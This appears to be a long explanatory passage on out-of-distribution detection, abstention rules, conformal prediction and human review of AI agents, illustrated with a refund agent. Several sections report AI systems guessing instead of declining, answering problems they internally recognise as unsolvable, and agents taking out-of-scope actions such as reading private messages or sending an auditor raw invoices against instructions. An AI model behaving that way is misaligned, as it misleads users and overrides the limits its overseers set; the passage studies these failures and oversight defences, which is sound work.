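Suppose a classifier sorts messages into refunds, deliveries and account questions. For each category k it produces a number z_k, called a *logit*, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

**Maximum softmax probability** is the largest of these probabilities:

s(x) = max_k p_k

The idea is that a model will spread its probability over several categories when a message fits none of them well.

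**Energy** uses the sum that softmax divides by:

s(x) = log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The energy score keeps the overall size of the logits, which the division in softmax removes. Suppose one message produces logits of 10, 7 and 6, and a second produces logits of 4, 1 and 0. Both have a top probability of 94%, but their energy scores are 10.07 and 4.07. If familiar messages usually produce large logits, the energy score can flag the second message, while maximum softmax probability cannot distinguish it from the first. The energy itself is the negative of this score, so familiar inputs have low energy.

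**Mahalanobis distance** uses the network's *features*, the list of numbers φ(x) it computes just before the logits. Let μ_c be the average features of category c, and let Σ be the covariance matrix, which records how much the features normally vary and how they vary together. The score is the negative distance to the closest category:

s(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a message 5 units from the average in the first has a distance of 25, and a message 10 units from the average in the second has a distance of only 1.

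**Nearest-neighbour distance** compares the input with individual training examples. If x₍k₎ is the k-th closest of them, the score is

s(x) = −‖φ(x) − φ(x₍k₎)‖

This score doesn't require each category to form a single cluster. Refund requests might form two, one of terse complaints and one of long letters, with the average in the empty space between them. A strange message that falls in that space is close to the average but far from every real example. Developers usually choose a k above 1, so that one stray training example can't make everything near it look familiar.

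### Why a network can be confident about nonsense

Softmax divides all the probability among the known categories and leaves none for "something else". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has a feature that separates dogs from cats, the classifier may label it "dog" with high confidence. A 99% probability of "dog" means that "dog" fits the picture much better than "cat", though neither may fit it well.

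A classifier can become more confident as an input moves further from its training data. The simplest two-category classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so doubling every feature doubles the gap between the two categories' logits. If the gap grows from 3 to 6, the probability given to the favoured category rises from 95% to 99.8%, even if no training example was anywhere near the doubled values.

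Measuring distance between features doesn't always reveal an unfamiliar input, because training keeps only the features that are useful for the task. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance separated the two barely better than chance. The training had not required the network to distinguish cats from other furry animals. Similarly, a classifier that only has to separate refund requests from delivery questions may place "cancel my subscription" in the middle of the refund requests.

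### Easy cases and hard cases

Researchers usually report two measures. The first is the AUC from the sepsis studies, which this field calls AUROC. *OpenOOD* (2022), the paper behind the field's standard testbed, describes it as the probability that a familiar input gets a higher score than an unfamiliar one. The second is the *false-positive rate at 95% acceptance* (FPR95), the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold lets 95% of familiar ones through. "Positive" here means familiar, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the system fails to flag, and a lower rate is better.

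Krumpl and colleagues compared 23 methods on OpenOOD and on collections of medical and industrial images. The table shows results for the four scores above and for PRISM, their own method, which combines features from several depths of the network before measuring distance. The network had learned 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large photo collection. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns, which are fairly easy to tell from ImageNet photos. NINCO and SSB-hard contain objects much closer to ImageNet's categories. Each cell lists the AUROC, then the FPR95.

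| Score | Textures (easy) | NINCO (hard) | SSB-hard (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.77, 70.5% | 0.77, 76.2% | 0.68, 85.5% |
| Energy | 0.49, 95.5% | 0.55, 94.6% | 0.54, 95.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.94, 26.2% | 0.83, 70.1% | 0.70, 81.3% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.94, 22.4% | 0.78, 77.9% | 0.63, 90.7% |
| PRISM | 0.98, 9.4% | 0.83, 70.3% | 0.69, 82.7% |

PRISM misses about one in eleven unfamiliar images on the easy set and seven in ten on NINCO. None of the 23 methods did well on the hard sets with this network. The lowest FPR95 was 59% on NINCO and 69% on SSB-hard.

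The energy score's results are surprisingly bad, and they depend heavily on the network. It averaged 0.87 with a smaller network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. With the ImageNet network, it rated handwritten digits as more familiar than ImageNet's own photos in more than four out of five comparisons. The ranking of methods also changed between fields. One method, which combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, averaged 0.98 on the medical images and 0.54 on ImageNet. It was the only method that needed unfamiliar examples to set its weights, and the weights that suited one kind of unfamiliar image didn't suit others. A buyer can't assume that a detector with good published scores will work on customer messages.

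The hard tests also have faults. Krumpl and colleagues looked at SSB-hard images that PRISM had accepted with high confidence, and found a "cruise liner" accepted as ImageNet's "ocean liner" and a photo labelled "black olives" that showed a pizza, which is an ImageNet category. PRISM was arguably right to accept both. Other researchers built NINCO to avoid such overlaps, so its figures are better evidence that hard cases are hard. Researchers also disagree about which tests count as hard. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists iNaturalist, a set of nature photos, among the near or hard sets, while Krumpl and colleagues count it as far, and PRISM scores 0.94 on it.

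A mistake in building a test can also make a good detector look useless. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector meant to flag memos among other business documents. Memos were in both the model's training data and the reference data that defined "familiar" for the detector, so it was right to accept them. After Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The retailer could easily make the same mistake if it rehearsed the arrival of a new kind of request by treating warranty claims as unfamiliar. It would first need to remove every warranty claim from the classifier's training data and the detector's reference data.

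Tests should also check that the detector accepts ordinary requests in unusual forms. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a "full-spectrum" test, in which the detector has to flag new kinds of object but accept familiar ones in altered images. A detector that sends a refund request to staff just because it is full of typing errors does little for safety.

### Fifty thousand alarms

Unfamiliar inputs are usually rare, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, as the fraud screen did once fraud became rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million messages are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

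| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 1,000 | 950 |
| Familiar | 999,000 | 49,950 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or 1.9%, are real. If staff spend five minutes on each false alarm, they spend more than 4,000 hours on messages the agent could have handled.

This detector is also better than any in the table above: its FPR95 is 5%, while PRISM's was 9.4% on the easiest set shown. If its FPR95 matched PRISM's on NINCO, the detector would catch 297 of the 1,000 unfamiliar messages and still raise 49,950 false alarms, so about one alarm in 170 would be real.

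For half of the alarms to be real while still catching 950 messages, the retailer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more unfamiliar messages. The retailer could instead run a second detector on everything the first one flags. If the second detector had the same error rates and independent errors, about 900 real alarms and 2,500 false ones would remain, so 27% of the remaining alarms would be real. Detectors that use the same network's features tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual gain would probably be smaller.

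A much larger share of alarms are real when unfamiliar messages are common. If the retailer launches subscriptions and 10% of messages concern them, the same detector raises 95,000 real alarms and 45,000 false ones, so 68% are real. Whether 50,000 false alarms are tolerable also depends on what each one triggers, since asking the customer an extra question takes much less effort than a review by staff.

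### What theory rules out

Better engineering can't remove all of these errors. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can, given enough data, get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector. They proved that in several settings no algorithm can do this for every kind of unfamiliar data. They also found conditions under which detection is learnable, and noted that the impossible settings don't always arise in practice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the theory to AUC and similarly concludes that there may be no single algorithm that works in all scenarios, but that some scenarios are learnable.

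A detector can't separate unfamiliar messages from familiar ones when the two look the same. Suppose half of the subscription messages, such as "Please cancel this and refund me," read just like messages about ordinary orders. A detector that flags 5% of ordinary messages will also flag 5% of that half, so even if it catches all the others, it will catch only 52.5% of subscription messages, however much data it has. Where the two kinds do differ, a detector trained only on familiar messages has no examples of the other kind, so its boundary between them is still a guess.

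Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think existing theory is very pessimistic about a technique that works reasonably well in practice. One reason is that the usual definition of learnability is *uniform*, meaning the same amount of data must be enough for every problem considered. If the amount may vary from problem to problem, several of the negative results become positive. The theory then fits experience better but gives the retailer a weaker guarantee, because the retailer doesn't know which problem it has and so can't work out how many messages are enough.

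### Are these methods answering the wrong question?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that the scores measure the wrong thing. Logit-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which known category applies, and feature-based scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. For instance, ImageNet photos that show several objects make models uncertain because more than one label is correct, even though the photos are familiar. Logit-based scores could barely separate these photos from photos of new categories, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Across 14 ImageNet models, the same kind of score accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

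Language classifiers had similar trouble. Li and colleagues tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another on two other collections of sentence pairs. When the uncertainty threshold was set to accept 95% of inputs like the training data, it also accepted more than 95% of one collection and more than 92% of the other, so the scores were almost useless for telling them apart. The first collection poses the same task as the training data, though, and the model may well have answered much of it correctly, so accepting those pairs isn't clearly a safety failure.

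The researchers also examined the usual remedies:

- *Training on sample outliers.* This improved detection in most of their tests, but it cut accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%.
- *Adding a category for "anything else".* A network that learned this category from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as outsiders, but not hamsters, which resemble the porcupines it had learned as a familiar category.
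- *Larger models.* These helped slowly. With features from a model trained on internet-scale data, even a detector that learned from labelled examples of both kinds fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard set.

Another remedy is to model how common each input is and flag the rare ones. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with this approach using a one-dimensional example. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. The values 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a detector based on rarity flags both or neither. But a value of 2 is about 7 times as likely to come from the unfamiliar curve, and a value of −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from the familiar one (the ratio of the two curves is exp(2x − 2)). The right rule is therefore to flag only high values. If the unfamiliar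 curve were centred on −2, the right rule would be to flag only low values. Choosing between these rules requires knowing something about the unfamiliar inputs.

The results of Balachandran's independent tests fit this account. In 19 settings without the memo mistake, a reader trained on labelled examples of both kinds scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data matched it. Still, the critique applies much more to hard cases than to easy ones. PRISM's 0.98 on Textures is useful whether or not the score measures the right thing in principle.

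Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, which is that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs wouldn't reliably detect mistakes. The refund agent may correctly handle a complaint about a product launched yesterday, then misread an ordinary message that mentions two orders. Guérin and colleagues propose judging a monitor by how many wrong predictions it stops. Their experiments found that a monitor's excellent scores for spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by those scores doesn't identify the one that catches the most errors.

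The best reply is to accept both objections and give detection a narrower job alongside other checks. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, including Guérin, divide monitors into three kinds in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). The first kind checks whether the system is inside its operating envelope, usually with simple rules. The second compares the input with the training data. The third looks inside the model, or at its output, for signs of an error.

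Researchers tested three monitors on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The second compared each image's brightness, colour saturation and two other simple properties with those of the training images. The third checked whether the model's internal activity resembled its activity during correct detections. Without monitors, the model made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. With all three, it made errors that no monitor caught on 10.5%. But the monitors also rejected 31.1% of the test images even though the model had handled them correctly.

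This is less impressive than it sounds, because the monitors rejected 41% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have cut the errors from 20.2% to about 12%. Most of the advantage over chance came from the third monitor. On its own it rejected fewer than 11% of images and caught errors on 4%, about twice what random rejection would have caught.

The second monitor was more useful when the researchers degraded the images. With a moderate amount of added noise, the model failed on 60% of them. The second monitor rejected every noisy image, while the third caught errors on fewer than 4%. So a comparison with the training data could recognise conditions in which the model often fails, although it was poor at predicting which images the model would fail on. This supports using different monitors together. Dario and colleagues say that their monitors still reject too many good images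 for use in safety-critical systems.

### Detection in a safety argument

An alarm can be justified even when the model's answer would have been right, because a safety case applies only under its stated conditions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), of the University of York, review the field from this angle in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. They criticise papers that treat "unfamiliar" as meaning "unsafe", since a system can handle a new situation well. But nobody can guarantee that it will, because the evidence for its safety comes from other situations.

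They distinguish three kinds of gap, using the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operating envelope. A rare European sign is inside the envelope, but the training data hardly covers it. A third sign may be well covered in the data, but the model failed to learn it. For the refund agent, the equivalents might be a message in Portuguese, an order paid for with three gift cards, and a common kind of request that the agent keeps getting wrong. The first gap needs a rule that enforces the envelope, the second needs more data, and the third needs further training.

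Detection can supply evidence at several stages of development:

- *Specification.* Developers set a measurable requirement for the detector, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given rate of detection. "A robust detector" isn't a requirement that anyone can test.
- *Data collection.* Detectors can find wrongly labelled or irrelevant examples, and reveal parts of the operating envelope that the data doesn't cover.
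- *Training and verification.* Alarms during testing point to regions the model hasn't learned. The detector's own accuracy can be one of the conditions for release.
- *Operation.* The detector checks individual inputs, and other methods look for gradual change across many of them.

The retailer might require that at least 95% of subscription requests reach staff, and no more than 2% of ordinary requests do. It would then need a few hundred labelled examples of each kind of request to show that the system meets this requirement. The result would hold only for subscription requests like those in the test, and would be little evidence of how the system would handle requests about the next new product.

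The detector can also fail, so the safety case has to cover it too. Hodge and colleagues distinguish *filters*, which use features of the model itself, from *wrappers*, which are separate algorithms placed around it. A filter needs less computation, but its performance depends on the model's, and a fault in the features can both cause a wrong answer and stop the filter from flagging the input. A wrapper can make its own predictions, which is closer to Hansson's independent barriers, though many wrappers still take the model's features as their input.

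Hodge and colleagues also warn that a detector's accuracy doesn't prove that the whole system is safe. Most research studies the model without following its errors through to their effects. They found only limited work on checking detectors in safety-critical fields, and they list the gap between easy and hard cases among the open problems. A detector therefore adds some support to a safety case but isn't enough on its own. A refund limit in the payment code, for example, still works when the detector misses something.

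### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model?

All of these methods depend on knowing what the training data was. A retailer that rents a language model usually doesn't know, because the provider doesn't disclose the data, which may include a large part of the public web. The provider may not give customers access to the model's features either. *What Remains OOD?* (2026), on models that combine images and text, notes that researchers commonly decide which data is familiar and which is unfamiliar before a test begins. The retailer has no reliable way to do this for a rented model.

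Some inputs will still be unfamiliar to such a model. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) says that even extremely large models remain limited by their training data, and can be confidently wrong on rare cases or when a field has changed. Familiarity with the web is also the wrong standard for a business. The model has probably processed thousands of discussions about cancelling subscriptions, none of which followed this retailer's refund policy. For the retailer, a better definition of "unfamiliar" is unlike the requests on which it has tested the agent, because it has that data and its safety claim depends on it.

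*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an agent's task as recognising whether a request is beyond its capability. That judgement is closer to what a retailer needs than comparing the request with training data, but it is hard to get from the model itself. In the Princeton tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash's stated confidence barely distinguished the airline tasks it completed from those it failed.

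*AP-OOD* (2026) keeps the older aim of spotting unfamiliar text. Its example is a recipe given to a model trained to summarise news articles. Many earlier methods need a classifier's categories, which a text generator doesn't have, so *AP-OOD* uses information about each *token*, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit. This can matter a good deal in a long message, where averaging over all tokens could hide one strange sentence. The method improved detection in summarising and translation, where the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar input is much clearer than in general customer service.

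In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of each next token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a category. This let them adapt out-of-distribution scores to detect *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. Their detectors need no extra training and only one answer from the model, and they were accurate on reasoning tasks, where earlier methods had done less well. They flag wrong answers rather than unusual requests, as Guérin and colleagues had recommended for monitors in general. However, they can raise an alarm only once the model has started to answer, so the system has to hold back any refund until the check is finished.

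The retailer can build a simple version of the nearest-neighbour score without access to the agent's internals. It would use a separate *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retailer would store the lists for several thousand test messages and flag any new message whose tenth-closest match is unusually far away. This would probably catch a job application or a request for legal advice. It would be much worse at catching messages about subscriptions, because they read so much like messages about orders. It would also still raise false alarms, at a rate that depends on the distance threshold.

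The retailer can do better if it can name the new kind of request. Hodge and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave CLIP, the captioned-image model, the names of the unfamiliar categories. CLIP then identified unfamiliar images that were close to the familiar ones with more than 90% accuracy. The retailer could likewise have a language model check each message against a list of topics the agent must not handle, but the list would cover only topics that somebody had thought of.

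For subscriptions, the best detector may be a check of the order record rather than the customer's message. The refund tool already requires an order number, and the order record shows what the customer bought. A line of code can therefore refuse any refund on a subscription and pass the case to staff, even if the message looks familiar. This is a check on the operating envelope, like the one on the aircraft's position, and it has no false-alarm rate to tune as long as the record is correct. The statistical detector is then needed only for requests that no database field describes.

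## When should a system decline or hand over to a person?

A database field can show whether an order is a subscription, but most of the refund agent's doubtful cases are ordinary claims that it may get wrong. The retailer needs a rule for which of these claims the agent should decide and which it should pass to staff. C. K. Chow's 1970 rule, the standard one for such *selective prediction*, compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of a handover.

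Suppose a wrong refund costs the retailer $200, counting the money and the work of trying to recover it, and a handover costs $10 in staff time and delay. If the agent's decision has probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × $200. The agent should act only if

(1 − p) × 200 < 10, which means p > 1 − 10/200 = 0.95

At 97% confidence, acting costs $6 on average and the agent should go ahead. At 90% it costs $20, and a handover is cheaper.

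The threshold changes with the costs. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* applies a single cost to every case, but *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of declining vary with the input. The cost of an error can also vary. If a mistake on a cheap order costs $30, the agent needs only 67% confidence, but if a mistake on a sofa costs $2,000, it needs 99.5%. The rule suits losses the retailer can price. There is no sensible price for giving a customer's address to a violent former partner, so the retailer should block that action in code rather than rely on a threshold.

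### What overconfidence does to the rule

Chow's rule assumes that p is the agent's real chance of being right. Suppose the agent reports 97% confidence on each of 1,000 claims but decides only 88% of them correctly. At 97% confidence, the expected cost is $6,000 for 30 errors, so the rule lets the agent act. The agent actually makes 120 errors, which cost $24,000, whereas handing over all 1,000 claims would have cost $10,000. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, warns that the rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as they almost always are.

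The retailer can correct for this by checking past claims to see how often the agent was right at each level of stated confidence. If the agent was right on 95% of the claims it marked "99%", the retailer can set the threshold at 99%. This doesn't help when an agent is almost as confident when it fails as when it succeeds, as some were in the Princeton tests. Such an agent would hand over claims more or less at random, whatever the threshold.

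Researchers describe this trade-off with two measures. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines *coverage* as the fraction of cases the system accepts and *risk* as its average loss on those cases. In an invented example, the agent is right on 99% of its 600 easiest claims, 96% of the next 250, 90% of the next 100 and 60% of the last 50.

| Claims the agent decides | Coverage | Errors | Error rate on decided claims | Total cost |
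|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | – | $10,000 |
| Easiest 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | $5,200 |
| Easiest 850 | 85% | 16 | 1.9% | $4,700 |
| Easiest 950 | 95% | 26 | 2.7% | $5,700 |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 46 | 4.6% | $9,200 |

The retailer spends least if the agent decides every group of claims that it gets right more than 95% of the time. Reaching the 1% error rate means deciding 600 claims instead of 850, which adds $2,500 of handovers to prevent $2,000 of errors. More handovers also require more staff. At 10,000 claims a day and five minutes per handover, 85% coverage needs about 16 people working eight hours each, and 60% coverage needs about 42. If the retailer doesn't hire them, customers with valid claims wait in a queue, and some will give up.

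### A guarantee that doesn't need trustworthy confidence

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The retailer takes 999 past claims that nobody used to build the agent, each with its correct outcome: refund, replace or refuse. For each claim it records a score for how badly the model's output fits the correct outcome, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to that outcome. It then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 950th as a cut-off q. For a new claim x, the set contains every outcome y that scores no higher than the cut-off:

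C(x) = { y : score(x, y) ≤ q }

With n past claims and an acceptable error rate α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

P(correct outcome is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

If the new claim is like the old ones, its score for the correct outcome is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with theirs, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This holds even if the model is overconfident, because its confident mistakes on past claims produce high scores, which raise the cut-off and make the sets larger.

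The agent can act when the set contains exactly one outcome and hand the claim to a person otherwise. But the 5% error rate applies to all claims together, so the rate can be higher among those the agent decides. If 800 of 1,000 claims get a single outcome and the other 200 get larger sets that always include the correct one, all 50 errors fall among the 800, and the agent is wrong on 6.25% of its decisions. The error rate could also be 20% for customers who write in French, even if it is 5% overall.

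The guarantee rests on *exchangeability*, the assumption that every ordering of the old and new claims is equally probable, so that nothing distinguishes the new claim from the others. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution satisfy it, but distribution shift breaks it. When the retailer's return period goes from 30 days to 60, for example, the cut-off still reflects the old policy. If requests from the second 30 days are 10% of claims and the sets contain the correct outcome for only half of them, the overall rate is

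0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

The error rate has risen from 5% to 9.5%, and nothing in the agent's output shows it. If only the mix of claims has changed (covariate shift), the retailer can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to past claims of the kinds that are now more common, provided it knows how much more common they have become. After a policy change, it needs newly labelled claims. Fraudsters who learn which stories get paid will also deliberately keep changing the mix.

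### Why language models guess

A language-model agent may also answer when it should decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) blame the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by declining. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the rubric of the tenth suggested that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. When they asked a language model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

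They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 95%, the penalty is 19 points. This is Chow's rule in another form: compared with a handover, a correct decision by the refund agent saves $10 and a wrong one loses $190, which is 19 times as much.

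Kalai and colleagues describe a real incentive to guess, and their arithmetic is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of the guessing this incentive explains, because they don't compare models trained under the two scoring rules. They do reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

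In 2025, stronger reasoning still did not make models reliably decline questions they could not answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Additional training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the fields this training targets. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found signs that reasoning models had internally identified a problem as unsolvable but answered it anyway. The refund agent faces a similar situation when a customer with three open orders writes "please refund the other one too", and it should ask which order the customer means.

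### What the guessing rate counts

The most current figures come from a test of factual knowledge with 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a "hallucination rate", defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, when it doesn't give the correct answer. A model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, gets 100 wrong and declines 300 has a rate of 100/400, or 25%, although only 10% of its responses are wrong.

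Leading models differ widely on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort share the lowest rate on the current leaderboard, 4%. In September, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, using an earlier version of the test.

A buyer needs to know a model's net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) as well as its guessing rate, because a model can achieve a low guessing rate by declining almost everything. In September the lowest rate on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, and it belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model with a high guessing rate can also make few errors. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads with 79% correct answers and a net score of 67. That implies it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21%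 it didn't get right and so a guessing rate of more than half.

Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. GPT-6 Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a rate of 92%, and Artificial Analysis found that the improvement did not reduce accuracy. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it still rewards guessing whenever the model has a better than even chance of being right, a threshold far below the retailer's 95%. The test also asks for facts from memory, while a refund agent can look up an order. Its results therefore suggest that a model may guess when the order record and the policy don't settle a case, but they don't estimate how many refunds it will get wrong.

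### People who follow the machine

So far we have assumed that a handover costs $10 and produces a correct decision. But people also make mistakes, some of them because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

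Other work finds a much weaker effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%, they abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong suggestion, and in 29 they fixed a mistake because of a correct suggestion. Time pressure didn't make switches to a wrong answer more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

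*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. A partial explanation is that many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, while experts doing their normal work showed little or no bias. The radiologists are an exception. People were also less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when the correction took extra work, according to a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

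AI advice can make people less willing to decline to answer. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped suspending judgement. Without a financial incentive, they answered more questions than participants without AI but were correct 27.5% of the time, compared with 75.9%. Paying for accuracy helped, but participants with AI still declined far less often than those without it. A support worker who receives a doubtful claim together with the agent's proposed answer may therefore be less inclined to ask the customer for more information.

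### Approving by habit

Agents often ask permission before they act, and people who see many such requests start approving them without much thought, which is called *approval fatigue*. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. It hired them for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command.

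Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of those that people refused. Combining the two would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful in an artificial environment than on their own projects. Even so, a plainly dangerous command should be among the easiest errors to catch.

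Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who were asked about every action approved 40% of those seven. Another group first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. Most people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have wanted, so not every approval was a mistake. But about a third of those asked about every action also let the agent read private messages.

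Some people stop reviewing an agent's requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not how it would affect the files.

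These results change Chow's rule. Let r be the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer corrects. A handover now prevents an expected loss of r × (1 − p) × $200 and still costs $10, so it is worthwhile only if

p < 1 − 10/(200 × r)

With a perfect reviewer, the confidence threshold for handing over stays at the original 95%. At the testers' rate of 13.6%, the retailer should hand over only claims on which the agent is less than 63% confident. At the 5% they reached late in a session, a handover never saves more than it costs. Coding testers aren't refund staff, so the retailer has to measure r for its own reviewers. The formula also leaves out valid claims that reviewers wrongly refuse, and counting them would make handovers even less worthwhile.

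### The case for keeping people

People oversee a system better when it asks them fewer, more meaningful questions. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users can judge whether a plan matches what they wanted, but by the fortieth command of the day they mostly see the request as an obstacle. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

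A person can also find out things the model has no access to. A support worker can phone the courier, recognise a customer from an earlier call, or see that the refund policy produces an absurd result in a case its writers never considered. Reviewers can correct errors that a second model would share with the first. These advantages are greater when the agent passes on an unresolved claim for someone to investigate than when it asks them to approve or reject a decision it has already made. The retailer gets more from its staff by sending them a few hundred real problems a day than by having them confirm thousands of routine refunds.

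### What a reviewer needs

Better information reduces approvers' mistakes, though it takes time to read. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, using one of four approval screens. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a harmlessly named file that it has filled with the raw invoices. The request looks fine on its own, and only the history shows what is wrong.

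| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

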